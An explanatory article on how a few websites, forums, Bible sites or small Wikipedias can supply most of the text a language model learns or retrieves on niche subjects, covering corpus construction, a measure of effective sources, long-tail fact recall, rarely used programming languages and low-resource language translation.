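# Niche subjects where a few communities supply most of an AI model's text

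## How a few communities come to supply most of the text on a subject

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn to produce text from statistical patterns in a very large body of existing text, called a corpus. A modern model's corpus holds trillions of words from millions of websites. On a popular subject such as personal finance, the model learns from thousands of publishers, who often disagree and sometimes correct each other. Many subjects have far fewer sources. Almost everything written about how to repair a discontinued synthesiser, or who is standing for a small town's council, may be on one forum, one wiki or a couple of local websites.

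Source concentration is the degree to which the text on one subject comes from few independent sources. Readers usually cannot see it in a chatbot's answer, because the prose is equally fluent whether the answer draws on ten thousand publishers or one.

### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model passages from the corpus, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The procedure adds up these penalties over the whole corpus,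 so a statement that occurs in a thousand documents affects the weights far more often than one that occurs in three. If 80% of the tokens on a subject come from one forum, then 80% of the model's training on that subject consists of predicting that forum's text.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, and its effect on rare subjects is often indirect. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes models that learn in post-training to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, or that adopt a generic style and drop the rare details. Even if a forum appears in none of the post-training examples, this stage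 will still affect how confidently the assistant repeats what it learned there.

Retrieval means looking up web pages or documents while answering. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can turn a question into several searches, send them to an existing search engine and reorder the results by its own criteria. Text from the chosen pages goes into the model's input next to the user's question. The model's weights don't change, so the pages affect only that conversation.

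A source can matter in one of these processes and be absent from another. A forum that closed years ago may still be in the pretraining corpus although search engines no longer list it. A notice that a town council posted last week is too recent to be in any finished model's corpus, but it can be the top search result today. Pretraining also draws on the whole corpus, whereas retrieval uses a handful of pages, and the number depends on the product. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) counted the pages that four products cited per question and found a mean of 17.8 for ChatGPT, 12.1 for Google, 10.0 for Perplexity and 4.5 for Microsoft's Copilot. A page ranked tenth would therefore be cited in a typical ChatGPT answer but not in a typical Copilot answer.

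AI search products also differ in how much they rely on a single website. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), the most-used website accounted for 27.1% of the source listings in Baidu's Chinese-language AI answers, compared with 6.6% in Google's Chinese answers and 5.5% in its English ones. Kerche and colleagues sent 49,207 requests about current events in nine Latin American countries to three search engines and four language models, and the language models returned a less diverse set of news sources than the search engines did. A community's share of the training corpus is therefore a poor guide to its share of the pages an assistant looks up.

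### How a website survives into a corpus

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a web archive built by a non-profit of the same name. The non-profit uses a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with three to five billion more each month. The archive leaves out pages behind a login, which include much of social media. This omission can have a large effect on a niche subject. If the enthusiasts talk in a private Facebook group, on a chat server and on one public forum, the archive will include only the forum.

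No crawler can fetch everything, so it needs a rule for choosing what to fetch. Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, a score based on the links between hosts (single web addresses such as en.wikipedia.org). The score of a host *x* is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over all other hosts *y*, where *d* is the number of links one must follow to get from *y* to *x*. A site that much of the web can reach in two or three steps therefore scores higher than a town newspaper with few links pointing to it.

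This rule has little to do with how useful a site's pages are for training. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, found a rank correlation of only −0.08 between how fully the crawler had covered a host and how many of the fetched pages passed a standard quality filter. Ostendorff estimates that each crawl left tens of millions of good pages unfetched although the crawler already knew their addresses, and that these were disproportionately on the sites of national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones.

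Garg, Zahid and colleagues at IBM (2026) studied the same gap in a single subject. In *Data Scout*, they crawled the web for mathematics and checked 1,000 of the collected addresses against Common Crawl, which lacked 63.2% of them. Only 3.3% of the sample was on hosts that Common Crawl had never indexed. Another 59.9% were individual pages, often deep within a site, on hosts it had indexed. So a specialist site can be in Common Crawl while most of its specialist pages are not.

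Filtering then discards most of the crawled text. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, began with 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and had 200 billion left after applying simple rules and removing duplicates. Developers often then apply a quality filter, which uses a small model to score each page and keeps the best. Wettig and colleagues ran two popular ones over the same 200 billion tokens. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the text before this step, 4.4% after FineWeb-Edu, which rates pages for educational value, and 12.4% after DCLM-fasttext. Text about games went from 3.0% to 0.6% with FineWeb-Edu and to 4.7% with DCLM-fasttext. A games forum could thus be nearly absent from one model's training data and prominent in another's, depending on the filter. The results may differ partly because DCLM-fasttext's creators trained it to favour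 pages resembling chatbot conversations and posts from the Reddit community "Explain Like I'm Five".

Deduplication removes pages whose text matches, or nearly matches, a page already in the corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined ten large corpora and found that about half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. In The Pile, over 60% were duplicates, largely because its builders had deliberately repeated some sources. The web corpus C4 had no exact duplicates, but it contained clusters of pages generated from a single template. Because deduplication compares wording, it keeps all forty versions of a mistaken claim that forty people have restated in different ways.

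### Why a diverse corpus can be narrow on one subject

The long tail of a training corpus consists of the many facts and subjects that each appear in it rarely. Badhe and colleagues describe a steep distribution, close to a power law, in which a small fraction of facts appear constantly and most hardly ever appear. There is no agreed point where the tail begins.

Garg and colleagues had a language model sort 100,000 documents from RedPajama-v2, a general web corpus, by subject. Finance accounted for 12.9% of them, mathematics for 1.35%, semiconductors for 1.0% and mainframe computing for 0.4%. People ask about much narrower subjects than these, such as a single error code on a single mainframe, and each of those makes up an even smaller share of the text.

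One website can supply most of the text on a subject while supplying very little of the whole corpus. According to *What's In My Big Data?*, even the largest website in C4 supplies less than 0.05% of the corpus. If a subject makes up 0.01% of a corpus, a forum devoted to it needs to make up only 0.008% of the corpus to supply 80% of the text on that subject. That forum would be far too small to appear on a list of the largest sites, and it would be one of a great many small ones. In their 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer.

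### Measuring source concentration

The effective number of sources puts a figure on this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

where each *p* is the fraction of the text on the subject that comes from one source. The sum in the denominator has a plain meaning. It is the chance that two documents, picked at random and independently, come from the same source.

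Suppose one forum supplies 80% of the text on a subject, a wiki supplies 10%, and ten other websites supply 1% each. The squares of these shares are 0.64, 0.01 and ten times 0.0001, which add up to 0.651. Dividing 1 by 0.651 gives an effective number of sources of about 1.5, even though twelve websites cover the subject. Ten websites with equal shares would give 10, and a single website would give 1.

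*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of news reading, instead uses the exponential of the Shannon entropy. This also gives *k* for *k* equal shares, but it gives more weight to small contributors. For the forum, the wiki and the ten small sites, the result is 2.4. The squared version suits this subject better because the concern is the dominant source.

The share of text that a few communities supply depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, eight hosts supply 33.4% of the tokens in the web pages but only 4.5% of the documents, because their pages are very long.

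The effective number of sources also depends on what counts as a single source. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) describes a corpus for the minority languages Cham, Khmer and Tày-Nùng in which vovworld.vn supplies 44.55% of the pages, vov4.vov.vn 37.32% and the Cần Thơ newspaper 14.90%. If each website counts separately, the effective number is about 2.8. But the two largest sites both belong to the national broadcaster, Voice of Vietnam, and counting them as one source lowers the number to about 1.4. It is just as easy to overstate concentration, because a blogging platform such as wordpress.com is one web address with a great many unrelated authors.

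A source's influence on a model can also differ from its share of the text, and a small source can supply much of what a model learns about one kind of thing. In *PashtoCorp* (2026), a corpus of the Pashto language, radio news makes up 35.6% of the documents, but words that occur only there make up just 0.9% of the corpus's vocabulary. Wikipedia makes up 0.7% of the documents, yet leaving it out of training lowered a model's score at recognising names in text from roughly 20% to 10.3%.

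### Why a hundred posts are not a hundred witnesses

A forum is arguably more than one source, since hundreds of people write there. Members contradict each other, and on a busy forum someone often corrects a wrong answer within an hour. Few single-author websites are corrected that quickly.

Still, the posts are far from independent. The same moderators decide what stays up. Newcomers read the pinned guide before they write and then repeat it. People paste old answers into new threads, sometimes for years after the product or the law has changed, and those who disagree with the prevailing view tend to leave. The posts also link to many of the same outside websites. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, *An Exploratory Study on the Repeatedly Shared External Links on Stack Overflow* (2021) found that 500 websites, 0.07% of those users had linked to, received 71.5%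 of the links. This figure somewhat overstates how much the posts share outside sources, because the most-linked site is where the forum stores its users' pictures.

Suppose each post gives an estimate of some quantity, such as the right dose or the right torque for a bolt, and the errors in any two posts have a correlation of ρ. Averaging *n* posts then reduces the error only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred posts are equivalent to a hundred independent ones if ρ is zero, about nine if ρ is 0.1, and about two if ρ is 0.5. In the last two cases, adding more posts barely helps, because the equivalent number can never rise above 1/ρ.

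Nobody seems to have measured ρ for factual errors on forums. The nearest figure, from Ostendorff, is for the scores that quality and topic filters give to pages. Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in those scores, which means a correlation of 0.43 to 0.62 between pages from the same host. If mistakes clustered that strongly, a hundred pages from one site would provide as much information as about two independent pages. Mistakes may well cluster less, because a site's style is probably more uniform than its errors. Even at a fifth of that correlation, the hundred pages would be equivalent to only about ten.

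### What the open corpora show

The share of a whole corpus that comes from its largest sites varies with how the builders put it together. RedPajama's builders deliberately added scientific papers, and over 12% of the corpus comes from arxiv.org. The ten largest sites in Common Crawl's news collection supply only 7.7% of it, according to *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026).

The best count for a single subject covers mathematics. For *OpenWebMath* (2023), Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues searched more than 200 billion Common Crawl pages for mathematical text. They filtered out pages that were not in English, not mathematical or badly written, removed near-duplicates, and then checked the largest sites by hand. The remaining documents came from 131,206 websites. Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer forums that includes Stack Overflow, supplied 17.99% of them, and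 Physics Forums supplied 4.75%. Based on the published shares of the twenty largest sites, the effective number of sources is between 25 and 27. Measured by characters instead of documents, Stack Exchange's share drops to 9.55% and the effective number rises to between 64 and 79.

So even in one of the best-documented technical subjects, a six-figure number of websites amounts to only a few dozen effective sources. Narrower subjects are presumably more concentrated, but nobody seems to have published site shares for niche subjects in a general pretraining corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* ranks sites for whole corpora, not by subject. Wettig and colleagues divide text into 24 broad topics, one of which combines mining, agriculture and manufacturing, and they give no site shares within a topic. Small languages are a partial exception, because corpus builders already sort text by language and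 can count the sites for each one.

Evidence about retrieval is easier to collect because assistants often list the pages they used. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) gathered 131,514 citations and found that 18% of the cited websites received 80% of them. Wikipedia received the most, with 5,800. These figures again describe a broad field. For most niche subjects, the claim that a few communities supply the text rests on how little text there is, on what assistants cite, or on experiments in which researchers control the text.

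### Reliability, bias and manipulability

A high concentration is not bad in itself. For a polling station's opening hours, one official page is better than fifty independent guesses. OpenWebMath draws heavily on forums, yet small models that Paster and colleagues trained on its 14.7 billion tokens did better on most of their mathematics tests than a model of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens of general text. Concentration makes the model depend on the qualities of a particular source, which can be assessed with three questions.

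Reliability is whether the model's answers are correct. Researchers can test it by comparing answers on rare and common subjects wherever the right answers are known. Concentration affects reliability because errors from one source do not cancel out. Separately, a model may not learn a fact that appears too few times in its training text, so its answers on a rare subject can be unreliable even when the few documents about it are excellent.

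Answers are biased if they lean towards the outlook of the people who wrote the text. This can happen without any false statements. Members of a forum about a food supplement are mostly people who chose to take it, and those who tried it and lost interest have little reason to post, so the overall picture may be too favourable even if every report is honest. Detecting this bias requires a comparison with people outside the community, and often there is no agreed correct answer to compare with.

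Manipulability is how easily an outsider can change the answers by adding or editing text. It depends as much on the amount of existing text as on how concentrated that text is. A hundred new pages would make up half the pages on a subject that previously had a hundred, but only 0.01% on a subject that had a million. New pages count in pretraining only if they are crawled and pass the filters, whereas in retrieval a single page that ranks well may be enough. A source can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A small wiki maintained by experts may be accurate and fair but still let anyone with an account rewrite it overnight. A manufacturer's own website is much harder for a stranger to alter, but it is not a good source for a balanced view of the product.

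## Rare facts and rarely used programming languages

Trivia questions are a convenient test of reliability because they have known answers. If a model's training corpus is public, a researcher can count the documents relevant to each question and check whether the model does better when there are more of them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* for models with up to 176 billion parameters. Those models are long out of date, but researchers studying rare facts still build on the study or dispute it.

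### Counting the documents behind an answer

Finding the relevant documents in 2.1 terabytes of text was the hard part. Kandpal and colleagues ran a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database of people, places and things. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The program took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

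A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful, so the counts are rough. Counting documents that mention only one of the two names was simpler but worked worse. It did not predict accuracy for questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

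The largest model in BLOOM, a family of open models, answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000.

The difficulty of the questions is unlikely to explain why models do worse on obscure subjects, because people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test the effect of the documents more directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4. They grouped questions by their number of relevant documents, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. There was little difference on questions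 that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which probably lowered its scores a little, but the experiment is still good evidence that more relevant documents make a model more accurate.

Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extending that line gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, though the paper's introduction mentions a figure a thousand times smaller. This was a very long extrapolation, since the BLOOM models differed in size by a factor of only about 300.

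They also doubted that more varied web text would help, because largely the same facts were rare in five corpora that different teams had collected, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### What newer models and retrieval changed

The extrapolation was far too pessimistic. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated two reasons for a wrong answer, which are that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but cannot recall it when asked. They tested storage by giving the model the original passage up to the fact and checking whether it could supply the fact. They tested recall by asking ordinary questions in different wordings and in both directions, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club and where Oasis played their first gig.

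GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts, but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points.

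Calderon and colleagues therefore regard many errors on rare facts as failures of recall. This seems right for recent large models and facts from Wikipedia, but it is less clear for a fact that appears only on a small forum. Developers value Wikipedia and often include it several times in the training data, whereas a quality filter may have removed the forum. Reasoning cannot recover a fact that was never in the corpus unless the model can infer it from something else.

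Retrieval avoids the recall problem by giving the model the relevant text. When Kandpal and colleagues gave their older models the right Wikipedia paragraph, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also helped, most of all on rare facts, even though it was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for those facts. On a niche subject, however, the search may return the same forum that supplied the training text, in which case retrieval helps the model accurately repeat what the forum says, mistakes included.

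### When sources disagree about a rare fact

Most tests of rare facts accept one correct answer, but in August 2026 Pan, Lu and colleagues tested models on facts for which published sources give different answers (*Blind Men and the Elephant*). They took web pages that scored low on the quality filter DCLM-fasttext and used a language model to find pairs of pages on related subjects that gave incompatible values for the same thing, such as two dates for one event. They generated 8,254 candidate questions from 4,127 of these conflicts. They kept a question only if an authoritative source, separate from the original pages, supported each answer and a human reviewer approved it. After they removed duplicates, 1,094 questions remained.

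The 32 models had to answer from memory, with instructions to give every value they remembered if they knew that reputable sources differed. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, only one of them to 45.3%, and a wrong answer or none to 2.4%. It has over a trillion parameters, about a millionth of the number in the 2023 extrapolation, yet it almost always remembered something correct about these obscure facts.

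Averaged over all the models, both answers were recalled 38.7% of the time for people, organisations and events, 22.7% for news, 12.0% for government and civic affairs, and 6.2% for consumer products and services. For consumer products and services, the models gave only one answer 62.1% of the time and neither answer 31.7% of the time.

Giving only one answer is not always a mistake. Sources list Mother Teresa's birthday as both 26 and 27 August 1910. She was baptised on the 27th and regarded it as her true birthday, so a model that gives only the 26th has answered well, although the benchmark marks it as incomplete. The missing answer matters more for a vote in New Zealand's parliament, where reports gave either 78 or 80 votes in favour because the tally was corrected. None of the 32 models gave both figures. Someone who hears only one cannot tell that there was a correction, or whether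 the figure came before or after it.

Pan and colleagues suggest that models do better on famous people and organisations because developers repeat Wikipedia in their training data. Another likely reason is that people have written about some of the disagreements themselves. Thirty of the 32 models gave both estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, and any decent article on the pandemic discusses the range. No model gave both reported dollar prices of the Freedom 251, a very cheap smartphone. Those prices come from separate reports, and probably few pages mention both. The results by type of disagreement fit this explanation. Complete recall was 38.9% when sources differed because of how they measured or estimated something, but only 18.0% when they simply reported different things.

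The researchers also counted how many documents in a public web corpus supported each answer. When support for the more common answer was higher by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, complete failures fell by 10 percentage points, but answers that gave only one side rose by 14. With the same increase for the less common answer, complete recall rose by 15 points. These are correlations, and the models' actual training data may differ from the public corpus. If the pattern holds more generally, a forum that dominates a subject will make models more likely to know something about it, but also more likely to leave out what everyone else reports.

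### Languages with little public code

Programming is a useful test case because a computer can test the answers, and because languages differ enormously in how much public text they have. Python has millions of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, along with a great many tutorials and Stack Overflow questions. A new language may have an official manual, a few hundred projects and one place where its users talk.

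*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on the same problems in nine programming languages. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are several generations old. The table shows the share of the hardest problems that the models solved on a single attempt, on average.

| Language | Public GitHub projects, July 2025 | Hard problems solved |
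|---|---:|---:|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 76.8% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 70.8% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.8% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 62.8% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 49.1% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 54.7% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 36.4% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% |

Models tend to be less accurate in languages with less public code, but the decline isn't steady. They do better in Lua than in R, even though Lua has about half as many projects, possibly because Lua looks more like Python. They solve a third of the problems in Racket but almost none in Gleam, partly because Gleam's first stable version came out in March 2024 and none of the models' known training data cutoffs is later than that month.

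With Gleam and MoonBit, the models mostly failed at grammar. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures were programs that broke the language's rules, compared with under a tenth in most of the better-known languages. The researchers trained two open models further on all the Gleam and MoonBit code and documentation they could collect, which raised accuracy on the hard problems to about 15%. The training text came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining.

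The choice of model also matters more for less common languages. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), leading models scored between 50.4% and 53.8% on four popular languages, but between 45.3% and 62.0% on four less popular ones. The top score was probably higher on the less popular languages because the model used to screen out easy problems was weak in those languages and missed more of them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that AI assistants succeeded more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones, and warned that this could discourage people from adopting new ones. If it does, those languages will have less public code for future models to learn from.

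### What documentation and compilers repair

A short guide to a programming language's grammar can make up for much of the missing training text. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, tested six models on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on the HarmonyOS operating system. GPT-5 solved 4.8% of 248 problems without help and 50.4% with a 2,146-token grammar guide in its input.

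Searching for help worked less well. GPT-5 solved 26.2% of problems when a search program supplied passages from the official documentation and 33.9% when it supplied examples of Cangjie code. The search often returned the wrong material. For a problem about splitting text, it returned documentation about lists, and the model then invented a function that Cangjie does not have. Across the six models, about 84% of the failures without help involved grammar from other languages, such as Python or Rust. That share fell to 30% with the guide, but only to 61% with documentation from a search. The models most needed the basic rules, which a search for a particular task rarely finds.

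A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules and reports where the errors are. GPT-5 solved 66.9% of the problems as an agent, which could read the documentation, compile its code and revise it over many steps. It solved 77.0% when it also had a working Python version to translate. Working as an agent used far more computing than giving a single answer, and weaker models gained less from it. Qwen3-Coder did worse as an agent (19.0% or 21.4%, depending on the software) than with the grammar guide alone (33.9%).

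Agents have since done much better than this in even rarer languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models in languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript but no more than 11% in any of the five puzzle languages, even when given the documentation. These languages are deliberately awkward, so lack of training text explains only part of the gap.

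Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems in four of those languages, with editable files and unlimited test runs. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% as an agent, up from about 2% in these languages when it answered a single prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 86.9%, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, scored 11.3%.

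The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code for them. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. So a strong agent can now work in a language it has hardly seen, partly by relying on one it knows very well. This is possible because the agent can run its code to see whether it works, but it can't test a claim about a local election or a food supplement that way.

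### Old and insecure answers

Compilers and tests also miss some kinds of bad code. As software libraries change, their developers mark old functions as deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using them even though they may still work. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time. An old answer may have been copied across the web for years, while its replacement appears only in the latest manual.

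Outdated code can also be dangerous. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes generated programs that fetch components from accounts whose owners have since changed the account name. The old address still redirects to the new one, but an attacker could register the old name and supply their own code.

A short piece of code for serving files from a website is a clear example of a community's mistake ending up in chatbots. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces the code back to about 2010 and follows it through community sites and teaching materials. The code takes the file name in a visitor's request and adds it to the path of the public folder. A visitor who puts enough "../" steps in the name can read private files outside that folder, such as the server's list of user accounts.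 The researchers confirmed that the flaw was exploitable in 1,756 public projects. Popular chatbots also produced the flawed code, even when asked for a secure version.

Some developers had pointed out the problem over the years, but most others did not support them. One reason may be that browsers usually remove the "../" steps before sending a request. Anyone who tested the code in a browser would have seen the attack fail, but an attacker can send requests without one. Many people could therefore have checked the code independently and reached the same wrong conclusion.

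Stack Overflow still holds many old answers, some of which recommend unsafe code, according to *SOSecure* (2025). An early comparison, *Just another copy and paste?* (2024), took Java questions from the site and found 302 security flaws in the human answers and 248 in ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. ChatGPT may not have copied its flaws from the site, since people and models could make the same mistakes independently. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a model's information about a particular library comes from Stack Overflow.

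Stack Overflow also contains many of the corrections to insecure code. *SOSecure* looks up discussions there that mention security problems in similar code, then prompts the model to check whether its code needs changing. This depends on people continuing to post warnings. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) notes that chatbots have already significantly affected Stack Overflow's popularity. If fewer people answer questions on the site, there will be less public discussion of newer libraries, and old answers will make up a larger share of what is there.

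### More documents or more sources?

These studies count documents or code projects, not independent sources. In Kandpal and colleagues' method, forty posts that repeat a forum's pinned guide count as forty relevant documents. Pan and colleagues required a separate source for each answer when they built their questions, but they counted documents when they analyzed the models' performance. No published study seems to vary the number of independent sources while keeping the number of documents the same.

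The closest experiments vary the wording or the type of text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on 40,000 synthetic documents about invented facts and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked about a fact directly, but the models became much better at connecting it with other things they knew. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that a mixture of blogs, textbooks and posts in the style of Stack Exchange taught facts better than any one of these alone on most measures. A few versions may be sufficient, since *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which five were enough.

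In all three cases, a language model wrote the documents from a fixed set of facts. The experiments can therefore measure how well a model learns the claims in its documents, but not how often those claims are true. A busy forum may be close to ideal for learning because its members restate the same points in many different ways, but they do this just as thoroughly when a point is wrong.

Suppose there are 200 posts about the right torque for a bolt, all copied from guides that each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If all the posts repeat a single guide, there is a 10% chance that all 200 are wrong. If they repeat five independent guides, with 40 posts for each, the chance that most of the posts are wrong is about 0.9%. Both cases have 200 relevant documents, so a prediction of accuracy based on that count would be the same for both.

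Researchers could test this with existing methods by recording which website each relevant document came from, choosing facts with similar document counts but different effective numbers of sources, and comparing the models' accuracy on those facts. Small software libraries would be a better subject than famous facts, nearly all of which have many sources. Public discussion of these libraries varies from one forum to dozens of sites, and researchers can check many of the answers by running the code.

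## Languages whose text comes mostly from scripture and a small Wikipedia

Small languages are among the few narrow subjects whose text sources researchers have counted. *FineWeb2* (2025) presents a web corpus covering 1,868 language-script pairs, so a language written in two alphabets counts twice. In 1,320 of these pairs, about 70%, more than half the documents come from Bible websites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bible websites account for most of this. The researchers labelled only sites that appeared across many languages, so the count would miss a single church's own website.

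Counting websites overstates how varied a language's text is. Sites such as ebible.org, bible.com and bible.is can hold the same translation, so they count as one source for most purposes. If one Bible translation supplies 75% of the text in a language and a small Wikipedia supplies the rest, the effective number of sources is 1.6.

### Why so much of the text is religious

Bible translators seek out languages that other publishers ignore. According to Evangelicals Now's *Translating the Bible with AI*, organisations such as Wycliffe and SIL International want 95% of people to have a full Bible in their own language by 2033. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!* (2022), Adelani, Alabi and colleagues noted that one research collection has Bible text in more than 1,600 languages and another, from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website jw.org, covers over 340.

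In these languages, much less text reaches the web from sources other than scripture and Wikipedia. For African languages, Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, blames weak government support, the higher status of colonial languages, and a shortage of keyboards and spellcheckers that handle the correct spelling.

Scripture is also convenient for building translation software. Because translators keep the verse numbers, a program can match about 31,000 verses between two languages without human help. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) found religious text in at least twelve of the papers it covered. It warns that the vocabulary of such text is archaic, and that models trained mainly on it are unlikely to work well in healthcare, education or commerce.

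### News in the language of the Bible

Adelani and colleagues measured this problem in 16 African languages, each with at least a million speakers. For 11 of them, the religious text came from jw.org, which also publishes lifestyle columns. For the other five, it came from the Bible alone. The researchers further trained M2M-100, a multilingual translation model with 418 million parameters, on the religious sentences, then tested it on religious text and on news.

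They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Every model scored much lower on news. The table gives the results for seven languages, including the largest and smallest drops.

| Language | Religious sentence pairs | Fall in BLEU from religious text to news |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ghomálá' | 8,000 | 95.5% |
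| Bambara | 28,000 | 93.5% |
| Luo | 31,000 | 93.5% |
| Setswana | 870,000 | 71.0% |
| Swahili | 872,000 | 69.3% |
| Zulu | 667,000 | 67.0% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23,000 | 59.3% |

More religious text helped, but even with 870,000 sentence pairs, translation scores fell by about 70% on news. Nigerian Pidgin did best despite having very little religious text, probably because it is close to English. These figures compare scores on two different tests, so part of the fall may be because news is harder to translate.

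The translations are more direct evidence. The model translated a Luganda sentence about Murasaki Shikibu writing the world's first full novel as "a full scroll of the first in all the earth". When it translated a Bambara sentence about a political transition resting on three pillars into French, it replaced the pillars with grasshoppers.

To fix this, the team had professional translators produce between 5,000 and 8,000 sentences of local news for each of 11 languages, which took one to four months, and used existing news translations for the other five. M2M-100 trained only on the news, usually a few thousand sentences, averaged 15.4 BLEU into the African languages and 17.7 out of them. Mixing in all the religious text gave 15.2 and 18.4. Training on the mixture and then on news alone worked best, giving 16.7 and 19.7. So the religious text, which was usually many times larger, added at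 most two points to the scores from news alone. The model now wrote "book" instead of "scroll", and its translation included the pillars again.

Training on news also improved translation of other text, raising the English-to-Igbo score on Wikipedia sentences from 2.8 to 19.9 on a variant of BLEU. Results were still poor for many languages. Translation into nine of the 16 languages scored below 15, and translation into Mossi scored 1.0.

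These were small models by today's standards, and a large current model can learn from far more text in related languages, so its losses are probably smaller. The problem remains severe when a model has no other text to learn from. In *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), models trained from scratch on 36,000 religious sentences in Guinea-Bissau Creole averaged 4.23 BLEU on ordinary dictionary sentences.

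Speech recognition seems less affected. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) used recordings of people reading the New Testament to train models that showed only slightly more religious bias than models trained on other material. A likely reason is that a recording largely determines which words are correct, whereas a translator has to choose between words like "scroll" and "book".

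### Wikipedias with very few writers

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and many have hardly any regular editors. National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?* recounts the discovery in 2020 that an American teenager who barely knew Scots had written about half of the Scots edition. The news site Verdict reported that the user had made over 100,000 edits since 2013 and created tens of thousands of pages. The teenager replaced English words one at a time, not always correctly, so the articles had English grammar with some Scots vocabulary.

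Scots varies by region and has no agreed standard, so an outsider could easily have mistaken the odd spellings for an unfamiliar dialect. The contributor apparently acted in good faith, but someone who wanted to plant text in a small language could have done the same. Counting articles would not have revealed the problem. If one person writes half of a site, its effective number of authors is below four, however many others contribute.

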